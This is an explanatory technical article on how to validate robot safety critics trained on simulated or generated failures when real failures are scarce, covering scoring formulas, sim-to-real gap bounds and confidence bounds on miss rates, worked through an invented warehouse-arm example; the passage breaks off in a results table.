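# Validating safety critics trained on synthetic failures when real failures are scarce

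## Safety critics, synthetic failures and the boundary to be checked

A safety critic is a learned function that scores a state and an action by how likely they are to lead to failure, or by how much safety margin remains. The state is the machine's situation as its sensors show it, and the action is what its controller proposes to do next. Critics come from robotics and reinforcement learning, where the controller is called a policy and learns by trial and error. Engineers usually attach the critic to a filter that allows acceptable actions and replaces the rest.

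A safety critic needs examples of failure to learn what leads to it. Real failures are rare and expensive, so many teams create synthetic ones in simulators or with generative models. A critic trained on these learns a boundary between safe and unsafe in the synthetic data, but nobody knows in advance whether it matches the real boundary. The team has to check this with very few real failures.

### Two kinds of score

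One kind of critic estimates the probability of a future failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, built such a critic under the name SQRL. Let I(s) be 1 if the state s is a failure, such as a dropped object or a fallen robot, and 0 otherwise. Then

Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s',a')]

where s' is the next state, a' is the action the policy takes there, E is an average over what may happen, and γ is a discount a little below 1. A failure scores 1, and any other state inherits the average score of what comes next, slightly shrunk. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps before a certain failure scores 0.73 and a state ten steps before it scores 0.35. A 39% chance of failing on the very next step also scores 0.35. The number therefore mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it would come, and anyone who reads it as a plain probability will underrate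 failures that build slowly.

The a' in the formula is chosen by a policy, so the critic's estimates depend on that policy. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that data from an early, random policy make a critic too pessimistic, because even cautious actions are followed by reckless ones. They therefore trained it on the behaviour of a policy that the critic was already constraining. They also let the agent fail freely in a practice environment before moving it to the target task, so they already faced the question of whether a learned boundary carries over from one environment to another.

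In the same year, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, designed a critic to overestimate the risk of actions it has little evidence about. Their training objective raises the risk scores of actions the current policy would choose and lowers those of actions already in the data. In simulated tasks, this cut the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. It could not cut the rate to zero, because an agent whose only signal is whether it failed has to fail a few times to learn anything.

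The other kind of critic works with a margin h(s,a), which is positive while all is well and negative once something has gone wrong. For a robot arm it might be the clearance to the nearest shelf, minus the clearance the rules require. The score is the smallest margin still to come:

Q(s,a) = min( h(s,a), Q(s',π(s')) )

where π(s') is the policy's action in the next state. Suppose the margins along a short rollout are 4, 2.5, 1 and 3 cm. Working backwards, the last step scores 3 and every earlier step scores 1. If the third margin were −0.5 instead, the first three steps would all score −0.5, including the opening one, where the arm still has 4 cm to spare. This is how a failure late in a recording becomes a warning early in it.

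The margin form comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the largest set of states from which a system can stay safe indefinitely. The theory does not involve a particular policy. *CrossSafe* (2026) uses the best available action at every step, so a negative value means that failure follows under any policy. For a critic tied to one policy, a negative value means only that failure follows if that policy continues. The critic's unsafe set therefore includes both the states where failure is unavoidable and those that a better controller could still rescue. This weaker meaning is the useful one for a filter, and it matches the definition of a hazard as a state and action from which failure follows unless something intervenes.

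### From score to filter

A threshold converts the critic's score into a decision to accept or reject an action. For a failure-probability critic, the team picks a threshold ε and rejects any action that scores above it. For a margin critic, the natural threshold is zero. The critic's boundary is the set of states and actions where its score crosses the threshold, while the real boundary is where actual outcomes change from safe to unsafe. A simple filter uses only the side of the threshold on which an action falls, so it can still work well if the critic's scores are inaccurate for safe actions far from the boundary. But scores that are all slightly too low can put many actions near the boundary on the wrong side, even if the critic ranks states almost perfectly.

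Filters differ mainly in what they do after a rejection. The least-restrictive filter in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) leaves the proposed action alone until the system risks leaving the safe set, and then a safety controller takes over. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) applies this idea to a robot hand that might drop an object. Bharadhwaj and colleagues resample from the policy up to 100 times and use the lowest-risk action if none passes. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model of the environment to predict violations a few steps ahead, and switches to a separately trained recovery policy when the predicted risk is too high. This reduced failures that needed human intervention by 73.1% on average while robots trained on real manipulation tasks. None of these fallbacks helps when the critic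 scores a hazard as safe, because the filter then does nothing.

### A warehouse arm, and two error rates

In an invented example, a warehouse arm lifts parcels off a conveyor and puts them on shelves. Its team has trained a critic on 500 simulated rollouts. The team has 30 real failures from earlier versions of the arm and from bench tests. It also has a complete log of 5,000 consecutive recent episodes, one parcel each, with 600 near misses and no failures. A near miss is a real event that came close to failure by some measure but did not end in one. The team assumes that about one episode in 10,000 contains a hazard.

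The critic can make two kinds of mistake. Its miss rate, also called the false-safe or false-negative rate, is the share of real hazards that it accepts as safe. Its false-alarm rate is the share of safe states and actions that it rejects. Overall accuracy is useless here because a critic that accepted everything would classify 9,999 of 10,000 episodes correctly while missing every hazard.

A low miss rate alone does not show that a critic is useful. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested world models, which are networks that predict what will follow from an action. Some also output a value for how well the task will go, and a cut-off at 0.5 turns that value into a crude critic. On one group of simulated tasks, their retrained model missed only 2.5% of the failing attempts but also rejected 99.4% of the successful ones.

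A critic's false-rejection rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per episode, and the episode is the natural unit for the arm. A critic that wrongly rejects 1% of safe steps, independently at each step, would interrupt about 63% of safe episodes that are 100 steps long.

The 5,000-episode log contains enough safe episodes to estimate the false-alarm rate fairly well. Estimating the miss rate requires real hazards, and at one per 10,000 episodes, the log should contain only 0.5 on average.

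### Why failures are scarce, and where teams get substitutes

The arm would need about 300,000 episodes to produce 30 more failures, even if nobody intervened to stop a hazard, and people often do. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, describe the usual practice in robot data collection, in which someone stops the robot as it nears an obstacle. The recording then ends in a state that breaks no rule but would have led to a collision moments later, which they call safe but infeasible. A method that uses only these recordings treats the last moments as safe, even though they are the closest thing to a hazard in the data.

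Improving the policy makes the shortage worse. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, analysed a critic much like SQRL's, which scores a state by the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the estimate rests on K sampled trajectories, the expected relative error is at most

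|ln γ| · σ/√K + (ln γ)² · σ²/γ^μ

With γ = 0.99 and K = 100, the bound is about 2% for a clumsy policy with μ = 20 and σ = 10. For a safer policy with μ = 200 and σ = 100, it is above 700%, which guarantees nothing. Yang and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the dynamics, a safer policy has a larger spread in states far from a violation.

Their measurements are stronger evidence than an upper bound, which can grow while the actual error stays small. Late in training, violating samples made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all of 14 simulated environments. Adding a second policy that seeks out violations kept about ten times as many violating samples in most environments. In the four environments where they measured the critic's error, the errors then clustered much more tightly around zero. The method is meant for simulators, since the equivalent on the warehouse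 floor would be crashing the arm on purpose.

Hence synthetic failures, which come from a simulator, digital twin, generative model or edited recording instead of from the real system.

- Perturbed simulation takes a success and spoils it: Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, shifted, rotated and mistimed good grasps to get 62,125 simulated trajectories, of which 13,577 involve failure.
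- A digital twin is a simulator rebuilt from images or scans of one particular workplace, and it can supply failures without risk to the robot, as Ahmed and Begum showed in *TAIL-Safe* (2026).
- A world model can generate video of failures that never happened, for instance by replaying the motion from a recorded failure in a new scene, as Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala did in *FailureGen* (2026).
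- Counterfactual rollouts start from a real, safe moment and run a learned model of the dynamics forward under other actions; PROCO, the method of Xue and colleagues, labels the results with a cost function that a large language model writes from a plain description of the safety rule.

Training models on synthetic failures predates the current tools. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) synthesised trajectories, some deliberately unsafe, and asked simulated users to label them. In a navigation task, the resulting model recognised every unsafe state, while the baselines recognised none. Simulation also lets a team choose which failures to generate. Real recordings are closer to deployment but require human labour, so *Guardian* (2025) combines real and simulated data.

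### How the learned boundary can be wrong

A boundary learned from synthetic failures can differ from the real one because the simulated physics or labels are wrong, because the generator never produced some kinds of failure, or because the policy has changed since training. These causes are worth separating because different evidence exposes each. Running the same action in simulation and in the real world reveals errors in the physics. Finding a missing kind of failure requires a source other than the generator, and detecting the effect of a policy change requires data from the current policy.

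If the arm's simulator gives cardboard too much friction, a corner grip that holds in simulation will slip in the warehouse, and the critic will accept it. There is good evidence that learned simulators err toward success. Xu and colleagues adapted a world model to a real robot's workspace using only successful demonstrations, then gave it action sequences that had failed on the real arm. For 65 of 71 failures, the predicted outcome looked more like success. Their test compares image representations and seems to overstate the problem. On a smaller set of 15 failures, it classified 13 predictions as successes, while human raters counted 8, still more than half. Zhao and colleagues found that five pretrained world models predicted object motion in simulated interactions barely better than a frozen copy of the first frame. The best model had 10.4% less error than the frozen copy, and two had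 more.

The labels on synthetic failures can be wrong even when the physics is right. Xue and colleagues check their cost function against up to 100 real unsafe samples and ask the language model to revise it if it misses any. Safety was worse without this step. They also show that a builder can choose the direction of the error. Their cost function deliberately marks states near a violation as unsafe, so their method, PROCO, almost never classified a state as safe when a reference critic trained on plentiful violations classified it as unsafe. This caution also reduced reward. When PROCO was added to one existing method, the average normalised violation cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60, and the average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

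Even if the simulator's physics is perfect, a critic can fail because the simulator doesn't cover every relevant situation. For example, the arm's simulator might vary the position and weight of parcels but never include a wet box whose bottom gives way. The critic's score for a wet box would then be extrapolated from dry ones. More tests from the same simulator would not reveal the gap, because they would lack wet boxes too.

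Results from Xu and colleagues give some idea of how well training on one set of failures carries over to others. They retrained a model on altered replays from one group of tasks and tested it on three other groups, measuring the chance that a random success outscores a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing. They compared it with a model given the same amount of further training without those replays. The retrained model scored 0.63 against 0.52 on one group and 0.59 against 0.47 on another, while both models scored 0.49 on the third. Training on one kind of failure can therefore help with others, but a team cannot count on it.

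Finally, the policy may have changed since the critic was trained. *Foresight* (2026) gives the example of a robot that must pick up a toy lion and then a banana. Some policies miss the lion and never recover, while another picks up the banana and goes back for the lion. A failure detector trained only on the first kind of policy may flag the recovery as a failure. In simulation, the detector scored 0.64 on the same ranking measure when it was trained on one policy's rollouts and tested on another's. The balanced accuracy listed beside it, 0.90, is higher than a single set of scores with that ranking could reach, so the result deserves some caution. *ReAP* (2026) gives a more encouraging example, in which a monitor that uses only camera images and proposed actions kept useful accuracy, without adaptation, on a policy it had not trained on. However, a filter needs its miss rate to stay the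 same at the same threshold, which is a stricter standard than useful accuracy.

Switching on the filter changes the policy, since each replaced action can lead to states the old policy never reached. Both of the warehouse team's data sources come from different conditions. Its critic learned from simulated rollouts of one policy, and its 30 real failures, the only direct evidence it has about misses, come from earlier arms and a test bench. Whether those failures resemble the next hazard closely enough is partly a statistical question. Conformal calibration, a way of setting the threshold from held-out scores, requires old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order.

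## Comparing the learned boundary with a known or measured one

For some simple systems a formula gives the real boundary, which makes any error in the learned one easy to see. A vehicle moving at speed v toward an obstacle needs a distance of

v² / (2μg)

to stop, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road and g is 9.81 m/s². At 10 m/s, that is 6.4 m with a friction of 0.8 and 8.5 m with a friction of 0.6. Suppose a simulator assumes 0.8 and the real value is 0.6. A critic that has learned the simulated boundary perfectly will accept every state more than 6.4 m from the obstacle. Between 6.4 and 8.5 m, a vehicle that cannot steer away will crash even with the brakes fully on, and the critic accepts all of those states.

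### Why a ranking score cannot validate the boundary

Researchers often evaluate critics by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking measure that Xu and colleagues used. For a safety critic, this is the chance that a random hazard gets a higher risk score than a random safe state, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

If the braking critic's risk score rises steadily as the obstacle gets closer, its AUROC is 1 both in the simulator and on the real road, because in each setting every hazard is closer than every safe state. But if the test states are spread evenly between 0 and 20 m, the critic misses 25% of the real hazards. This share is 1 − 0.6/0.8, so it would be the same at any speed.

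AUROC cannot detect the error because it depends only on the order of the scores, while the filter's decisions also depend on the threshold. Testing at many speeds would not help. For example, a critic could score each state by the friction the vehicle would need to stop, v²/(2gd), where d is the distance to the obstacle. This score ranks states perfectly at every speed and on every road, even if the critic wrongly sets the threshold at 0.8 instead of 0.6. A test set full of easy cases, such as obstacles 100 m away, will also give a high AUROC to a critic that ranks states near the boundary badly.

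A low AUROC on real data means that no threshold will separate hazards from safe states well, but the current threshold can be badly placed even when the AUROC is high.

### Benchmarks with a computed boundary

When the boundary has no formula but the dynamics are known exactly, a solver can compute it on a grid of states. In one such comparison, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* found that learned boundaries mostly lay inside the computed one, which is the cautious side. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so larger systems need another reference. Usually this comes from simulating the system from many starting states and seeing which trajectories fail.

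Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a dissertation completed in October, used both references on 15 simulated systems with between 2 and 13 state variables. He trained the same network in three ways:

- With no labelled data, the network learned only to satisfy the differential equation that the true safety margin obeys.
- With full-control data, it also learned from example states, whose margins came from a random search over control sequences.
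- With vertex-restricted data, the search for those margins tried only extreme inputs, such as full torque in either direction.

The table gives results for five of the systems, averaged over five training runs. The first number in each cell is the fraction of accepted states from which the system fails, and the second is the fraction of the state space made up of states that the critic accepts and that are safe in simulation.

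| System | No data | Full-control data | Vertex-restricted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 100%; 0.00 | 0.00%; 0.08 | 0.00%; 0.22 |
| Cart-pole | 88.1%; 0.06 | accepts nothing | 0.16%; 0.32 |
| Landing rocket | 76.5%; 0.09 | 56.4%; 0.02 | 1.17%; 0.24 |
| Quadruped trunk | 99.98%; 0.00 | accepts nothing | 0.07%; 0.07 |
| Quadrotor | 5.75%; 0.88 | 1.21%; 0.91 | 1.07%; 0.91 |

Training without data failed even on the pendulum, which has only two state variables. Training often settled on a constant function, which also satisfies the differential equation. Four of the five pendulum runs produced a critic that rejected every state, and the fifth accepted only states that led to failure. Full-control data gave an empty safe set in every run on the cart-pole, the quadruped trunk and a vertical drone. Vertex-restricted data kept the share of accepted states that led to failure below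 1.2% in all 15 runs.

The physics was exact throughout, so these errors come from the labels and the learning. Saving the pendulum takes sustained full torque, which a random search rarely tries, so the labels were too pessimistic for many states that a good controller could save. Labels can also be too optimistic. For an underwater vehicle, searching only 0.8 seconds ahead, less than the vehicle's braking time, raised the failing share from about 1.2% to 3.9%.

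The pendulum row also shows why an error rate should be reported with the size of the accepted set. Two critics have a failing share of zero, but one accepts about a third as much of the state space as the other. For this reason, *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports both the volume a critic accepts and the part of that volume that passes a statistical test, with a violation rate of at most 1%.

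The first number in each cell, which Derajić calls the false-safe rate, is the share of accepted states that are actually hazardous. The miss rate is the share of real hazards that the critic accepts, and it can be calculated from his figures. With vertex-restricted data, the rocket and the quadrotor have almost the same false-safe rate, 1.17% and 1.07%. But hazards make up about 71% of the rocket's state space and only about 8% of the quadrotor's, so the rocket critic misses about 0.4% of hazards and the quadrotor critic misses about 12%.

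For the seven systems with at most four state variables, Derajić also measured the overlap between the accepted set and the set computed on the grid, defined as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Vertex-restricted data gave overlaps of 93% to 99.8%. These overlaps are hard to compare across systems. In the benchmark's simple car model, for example, about 93% of the state space is safe, so a critic that accepted every state would score about 93%.

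All of these comparisons test a critic against the model it learned from. *VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) also tested one of its critics on a real delivery robot, which avoided pedestrians in all ten trials. The safety score still fell slightly below zero as people passed, because the training model leaves out the real robot's wheel slip and sensor lag. The team had allowed for such differences by adding 5 cm to the radii of both robot and pedestrian during training. Choosing such a margin based on evidence requires measuring how much the model differs from reality.

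### Paired runs in simulation and reality

A paired test runs the same actions from the same initial state in the simulator and on the real machine, then compares the outcomes. The warehouse team could record a real lift, set up the simulator with the same parcel in the same position, replay the recorded commands, and see whether the simulated parcel ends up where the real one did.

Comparing simulated and real events case by case is stricter than comparing overall statistics, which can agree even when the simulator is wrong about every event. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, gives the example of a self-driving truck that brakes hard equally often in both settings, but for a falsely detected pedestrian in simulation and for scraps of tyre on the real road.

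*FactoryNet* (2026), a dataset of industrial robot recordings, includes a test with 1,155 pairs of real and simulated runs. The test replayed in simulation the commanded joint positions from real pick-and-place runs on a small robot arm. On average, the joint angles differed by 3.7 degrees and the tool positions by 13 mm. The motor-current distributions differed by 0.83 A. Part of the position error arose because the simulated gripper was different from the real one. The comparison also stretched each phase of the task to a common length and logged the simulation only ten times a second, so it could miss a brief slip.

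In the dataset's other experiments, agreement between simulated and real motion did not guarantee agreement about failures. A model trained only on data from a later version of the simulator recognised which stage of the task a real arm was in with 67% to 76% of the accuracy of a model trained on real data. Fault detectors trained in the same simulator had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.58 on real arms, indistinguishable from guessing. Much of the evidence of a fault was in the motor current, which the simulator reproduced badly. When the team calibrated the simulator to one fault, a parcel of the wrong weight, the AUROC on motor current rose to between 0.91 and 0.98. That calibration used real examples of the fault, and it did not carry over to a second robot.

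Waabi, a self-driving truck company that Urtasun founded and runs, reports a much closer match. It recreates real driving scenes in its simulator, has the same driving software control the simulated truck, and compares the simulated and real paths. The company gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, calculated as 100 × (1 − average relative distance). In TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun said this means predicting positions to within 10 cm after 30 m of driving. The scenes last about 20 seconds, in which a truck travelling at 30 m/s covers 600 m. If the error grew in proportion to distance, it would reach about 2 m by the end, roughly half the width of a lane.

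The score is the company's own figure, and Urtasun's post doesn't break it down by type of manoeuvre. The five scenes in the post are lane changes, merges and an exit, though TTNews reports the full set includes hard braking. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the rival company Wayve, called the match a strong result but said its significance was unclear without technical details.

### From pairs to a bound on the gap

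To decide how far to move its boundary, a team needs an upper limit on the gap, not just an average. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) gives a simple way to get one. The team draws N pairs of states and inputs independently from some distribution, runs each pair for one step in simulation and on the real system, and records the largest discrepancy. If more than a fraction ε of all possible draws had a larger discrepancy, the chance of missing every one of them in N tries would be at most (1 − ε)^N. So with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the largest observed discrepancy is an upper limit for at least a fraction 1 − ε of future draws. With 59 pairs, the limit holds for at least 95% of draws with 95% confidence.

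Akella and colleagues then test the controller in the simulator, adding random disturbances up to that size at every step. Controllers that passed then steered small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot around obstacles without further tuning.

The same idea can correct a critic's boundary. In the braking example, the simulator assumes a maximum deceleration of 7.8 m/s². If hard-braking pairs showed that this value was too high by at most 2 m/s², the team could recompute the stopping distance with 5.8 m/s² and get about 8.6 m, just beyond the real boundary.

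The guarantee has two weaknesses for rare failures. It covers one step at a time, so if each step has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the bound, a run of 100 steps stays within it only 37% of the time. It also leaves a fraction ε uncovered, and all the hazards may fall in that fraction. If a team applied the method to whole episodes and had 1,155 independent pairs, the largest gap would cover all but 0.26% of episodes with 95% confidence. The warehouse arm's hazards occur in only 0.01% of episodes, and reducing ε to that level would take about 30,000 pairs.

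Other methods let the bound vary from state to state instead of applying the worst gap everywhere. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a network to output such a bound and guarantee it even for states they did not sample. However, they measure the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, so the bound does not cover errors in the detailed simulator itself. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the approach to systems with random noise, but its bound covers only the average next state and can miss occasional deviations from that average.

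Pairs can also correct a simulated success rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run many simulations, repeat a random subset on the real robot, and add the average real-minus-simulated difference to the simulated average. If the simulator gives 90% success and the real robot does 10 points worse on the pairs, the estimate is 80%. The method gives a valid confidence interval and needed 20–25% fewer real trials in their experiments. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, remove the need for pairs. Their interval remains valid however inaccurate the simulators are, because simulated results only guide how the method weighs each new real result.

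Both methods estimate an average over the conditions tested. A team could apply the pairing method to its critic by recording a 1 whenever the critic accepts an action that then fails. But if none of the pairs contains a failure, either in simulation or in the real world, the correction is zero and the team has only the simulator's estimate.

### Choosing where to collect the pairs

Pairs from ordinary operation test a simulator where its errors matter least. Suppose the vehicle brakes gently from 10 m/s, at 3 m/s². It stops in 16.7 m whether the available friction is 0.6 or 0.8, because it needs only 0.31. The simulated and real stopping distances match even if the simulator has the wrong friction, so the pair gives no information about the error that will cause a crash. The same is true of a parcel held well within the gripper's limits.

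Even if the team adds a few hard cases, averaging over all cases can hide the errors in them. For example, a simulator might predict 99 gentle stops with no error but predict 6.4 m for one emergency stop in which the vehicle takes 8.5 m. The relative error is 25% for the emergency stop but averages 0.25% over all 100 stops. A formula like Waabi's would give this simulator 99.75%, even though it is wrong about the only stop that depends on friction. Errors at the moment of contact or loss of grip need to be reported separately, and for these the largest error is more useful than the mean.

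A team can sometimes reach these conditions safely, for example by braking hard on an empty track or having the arm lift padded test boxes with a weaker and weaker grip until they slip. These tests directly measure one part of the boundary, the point where grip is lost in each world, but they cover only the kinds of failure that someone thought to stage.

Real failures are another source of pairs. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that, after failing at a task, reconstructs the scene in simulation and repeats the action there. If the simulated result matches the real one, the method attributes the failure to the robot's learned predictions, and otherwise to the simulator. The warehouse team could replay its 30 real failures this way and count how many also fail in simulation. But if it then adjusts the simulator's friction until more of them do, those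 failures have helped build the failure generator, and the team can no longer use them as an independent test of the critic.

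## Testing on real failures kept out of training

The most direct test of a critic is to run it on real failures kept out of its training and count how many it misses. The warehouse team would freeze the critic and its threshold, feed it the states and actions from each of the 30 recorded failures, and check whether it rejects an action in time to prevent the failure.

The team has to decide what counts as "in time" before it looks at the results. If any rejection counts as a catch, a critic that rejects 1% of steps at random appears to catch 63% of failures in 100-step recordings without detecting anything. If a rejection counts only in the last ten steps at which the arm could still save the parcel, the figure falls to just under 10%. Santhosh and colleagues built a detector that watches video of a robot. Before they fine-tuned it, it raised an alert during 25 of 36 real failures but also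 during all 41 failure-free episodes, so the raw count of failures caught was misleading.

### How much 30 failures can show

Suppose the critic catches all 30 failures. If its true miss rate is m and the failures are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − m)^30. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%. For n failures and no misses, it is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a critic catches all 30 failures in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 9.5%. A critic that misses one hazard in eleven would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 failures with no misses, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

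A single miss weakens the result considerably. The team now needs the value of m at which the chance of at most one miss in 30 is 5%:

(1 − m)^30 + 30m(1 − m)^29 = 0.05

If a critic misses one of 30 real failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 14.9%. If it misses two, the bound is 19.5%. A critic with one miss would have to be tested on 93 failures in total to bring the bound down to 5%.

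These bounds apply to the overall mix of failures in the test. Suppose the 30 failures consist of 20 slips, 7 collisions and 3 burst boxes. Even if the critic catches all 30, the bounds for each type are 13.9% for slips, 34.8% for collisions and 63.2% for burst boxes.

Miss rates can differ this much between kinds of failure in practice. In a second experiment, Santhosh and colleagues trained two vision-language models, which take both images and text, on a mix of real and generated recordings, then tested them on real recordings of three tasks. Their percentages imply 120 failures per task. Both models recognised all 120 failures to put an object in a box and 116 of the 120 failures to put a can in a drawer. But one model recognised only 64 of the 120 failures to fit a vial and a test tube into a rack, and the other only 58. Pooling the tasks gives miss rates of 17% and 18%, which are far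 from either model's miss rate on any single task.

The bound also assumes that the test failures are a random sample of the hazards the critic will face. If 10% of future hazards are of a kind absent from the 30 recordings, such as the wet box, the critic might miss all of them. The upper bound on its overall miss rate is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.095, or about 19%.

### Repeated recordings of one fault

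Thirty recordings may contain far fewer than 30 independent failures. Suppose they come from six faults, such as a worn gripper pad or a loose camera, with five recordings of each. If the critic reacts the same way to every recording of a fault, the recordings amount to only six independent tests. A perfect score would then show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 39%.

A common correction divides the number of recordings by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of recordings per fault and ρ is the correlation between results for the same fault. With k = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 30 recordings count as 10, and the bound is 26%. But the team can't estimate ρ from a perfect score, because every result is the same. The 39% bound on the average miss rate across faults holds for any value of ρ, provided the faults themselves are independent.

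The same problem arises with recordings from a single session, which share lighting, camera positions and operators. It is worse with generated data. Santhosh and colleagues produced 108 candidate videos by placing the motion from each of 27 real failures into two scenes and rendering each combination twice. Testing a critic on all 108 would have covered only 27 different failure motions.

### What "held out" has to exclude

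A failure is held out only if it had no influence on the critic under test. That rules out more than the critic's own training data:

- **Recordings that built the generator.** These include failures whose motion the generator copies, footage used to train a world model, and failures used to adjust a simulator's friction.
- **Recordings that chose the critic.** If the team used a failure to pick a training checkpoint, a network size or a mix of data, that failure has already influenced the result.
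- **Recordings that set the threshold.** A team can always lower a threshold until the critic catches all 30 failures, so a perfect score obtained this way says nothing about the next one.
- **Close copies of any of these.** If a team splits generated videos at random, versions of the same real failure will end up in both training and test data. Splitting the original episodes before generating anything avoids this.

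Choosing a critic by its score on the held-out failures can make it look better than it is, which is easy to overlook because choosing involves no training. Suppose a team compares ten checkpoints, each with a true miss rate of 10% and so a 4.2% chance of catching all 30 failures. If their errors are independent, there is a 35% chance that at least one gets a perfect score, and the team will probably choose that one. The team can correct for this by dividing the 5% error allowance by ten. The upper bound on the miss rate after a perfect score then becomes 1 − 0.005^(1/30), or 16.2%, and it holds even if the checkpoints make similar errors.

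Another solution is to set some recordings aside for selection. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception detectors for language models, reserved 50 samples from each of three test datasets for choosing the best detector overall and never reused them for evaluation. With only 30 failures, this leaves few for testing. If the warehouse team uses 15 for selection and 15 for testing, the best bound it can get is 18.1%.

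A test set also becomes less reliable once the team uses its results to improve the critic. If the critic misses one of the 30 failures and the team retrains it until it catches that one, the new score of 30 out of 30 does not support the 9.5% bound. The team needs new failures to test the new critic.

### Which failures get recorded

Even a properly held-out set can misrepresent real failures if some are more likely than others to be logged. People stop the robot before some failures happen, and automatic checks miss some that do.

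*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines episodes that a robot logs as successes although the task failed. In two simulated tasks with a two-armed robot, the success check used only the robot's joint and gripper readings. A detector could find almost all of the hidden failures from those same readings when the robot misplaced a cube while passing it between its arms, but the detector also needed camera images when the robot failed to fit a peg into a socket.

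A critic that relies on the same sensors as the success check may miss the same failures that the log leaves out. Suppose 30% of the warehouse arm's failures go unnoticed, and the critic catches half of those and all the others. A test on logged failures will show no misses, but the critic's true miss rate is 15%. Collecting more logged failures will tighten the bound on the miss rate without correcting this error. The team would have to find unnoticed failures another way, for instance by tracing damaged parcels back to the episodes in which the arm handled them.

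An earlier safety filter distorts the log in the other direction because it prevents the failures it detects, leaving mainly those it missed. A new critic that resembles that filter will score worse on the recorded failures than it would on all hazards.

People can also remove failures after recording them. Santhosh and colleagues excluded a recording in which the robot dropped an object during transport, because it did not fit their categories of failure. That is reasonable for comparing detectors on defined categories, but a team validating a critic should keep such a recording, since it may be the only evidence about a kind of failure the generator never produced.

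### FailureGen's 36 real failures

Santhosh and colleagues' evaluation of their FailureGen system is a good example of how much a small test on real data can show. They used a two-armed robot that picked up reels of electronic components, passed them from one arm to the other and stacked them. They trained one detector on 66 real episodes and another on the same episodes plus 75 generated failure clips. They chose checkpoints and thresholds on 14 other recordings, then tested both detectors on a separate session with 36 failures in 33 episodes and 41 episodes without failures.

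| Training data | Failures detected | Exact 95% interval | Clean episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 28 of 36 (78%) | 61–90% | 5 of 41 |
| Real and generated | 33 of 36 (92%) | 78–98% | 0 of 41 |

The intervals are two-sided, with 2.5% in each tail. For the detector trained with generated failures, the interval's upper limit for the miss rate is 22.5%.

The overlap between the two intervals does not settle whether the generated data helped, because both detectors were tested on the same 36 failures. An exact paired test uses only the failures on which they disagree. At best, the new detector caught everything the old one did, plus five more failures. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and all five would favour the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)^5, or 0.06. If the new detector gained six failures and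 lost one, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 0.13. The improvement in detection is therefore not significant at the usual 0.05 level even in the best case.

The detector also raised fewer false alarms, which strengthens the case somewhat because a detector can always catch more failures by raising more alarms. All five disagreements on clean episodes favoured it, and the probability of this happening by chance is again 0.06. If all ten disagreements favoured it and were independent, the combined probability would be 0.002. However, people reviewed only part of the test annotations, and they corrected labels and excluded recordings after inspecting false positives. Such a review can reduce the number of false alarms, but it will not find failures that both the detectors and the original labels missed.

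Training choices unrelated to synthetic failures also had a large effect. The table gives the better of two detectors trained only on real data. The other was trained for fewer steps, and on equal numbers of failing and safe examples instead of five safe ones for each failing one. It detected 21 failures, seven fewer than the better detector. Adding generated data to the better detector raised its count by five.

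These figures also measure how well FailureGen's detector recognises a failure while it is happening, which is a different ability from the one a safety filter needs. An alert at any point during the failure counts as a detection, but for a critic, an alert after the reel has left the gripper would be a miss.

### From simulated failures to real ones

FailureGen's detectors all trained on both real and synthetic failures. A stricter test of synthetic data is to train a detector without real examples and then evaluate it in the real world.

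In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to judge whether a robot had done what its instruction asked. They created failures by pairing recordings of successful runs with the wrong instruction, such as a video of a robot lifting a red block with an instruction to lift the blue one. They trained the model on simulated recordings, then tested it on new simulated recordings and on 276 real ones, half of them with the wrong instruction. The results below are for one camera view. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the last two rows are derived from the published scores, assuming success is the positive class.

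| Measure | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| F1 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
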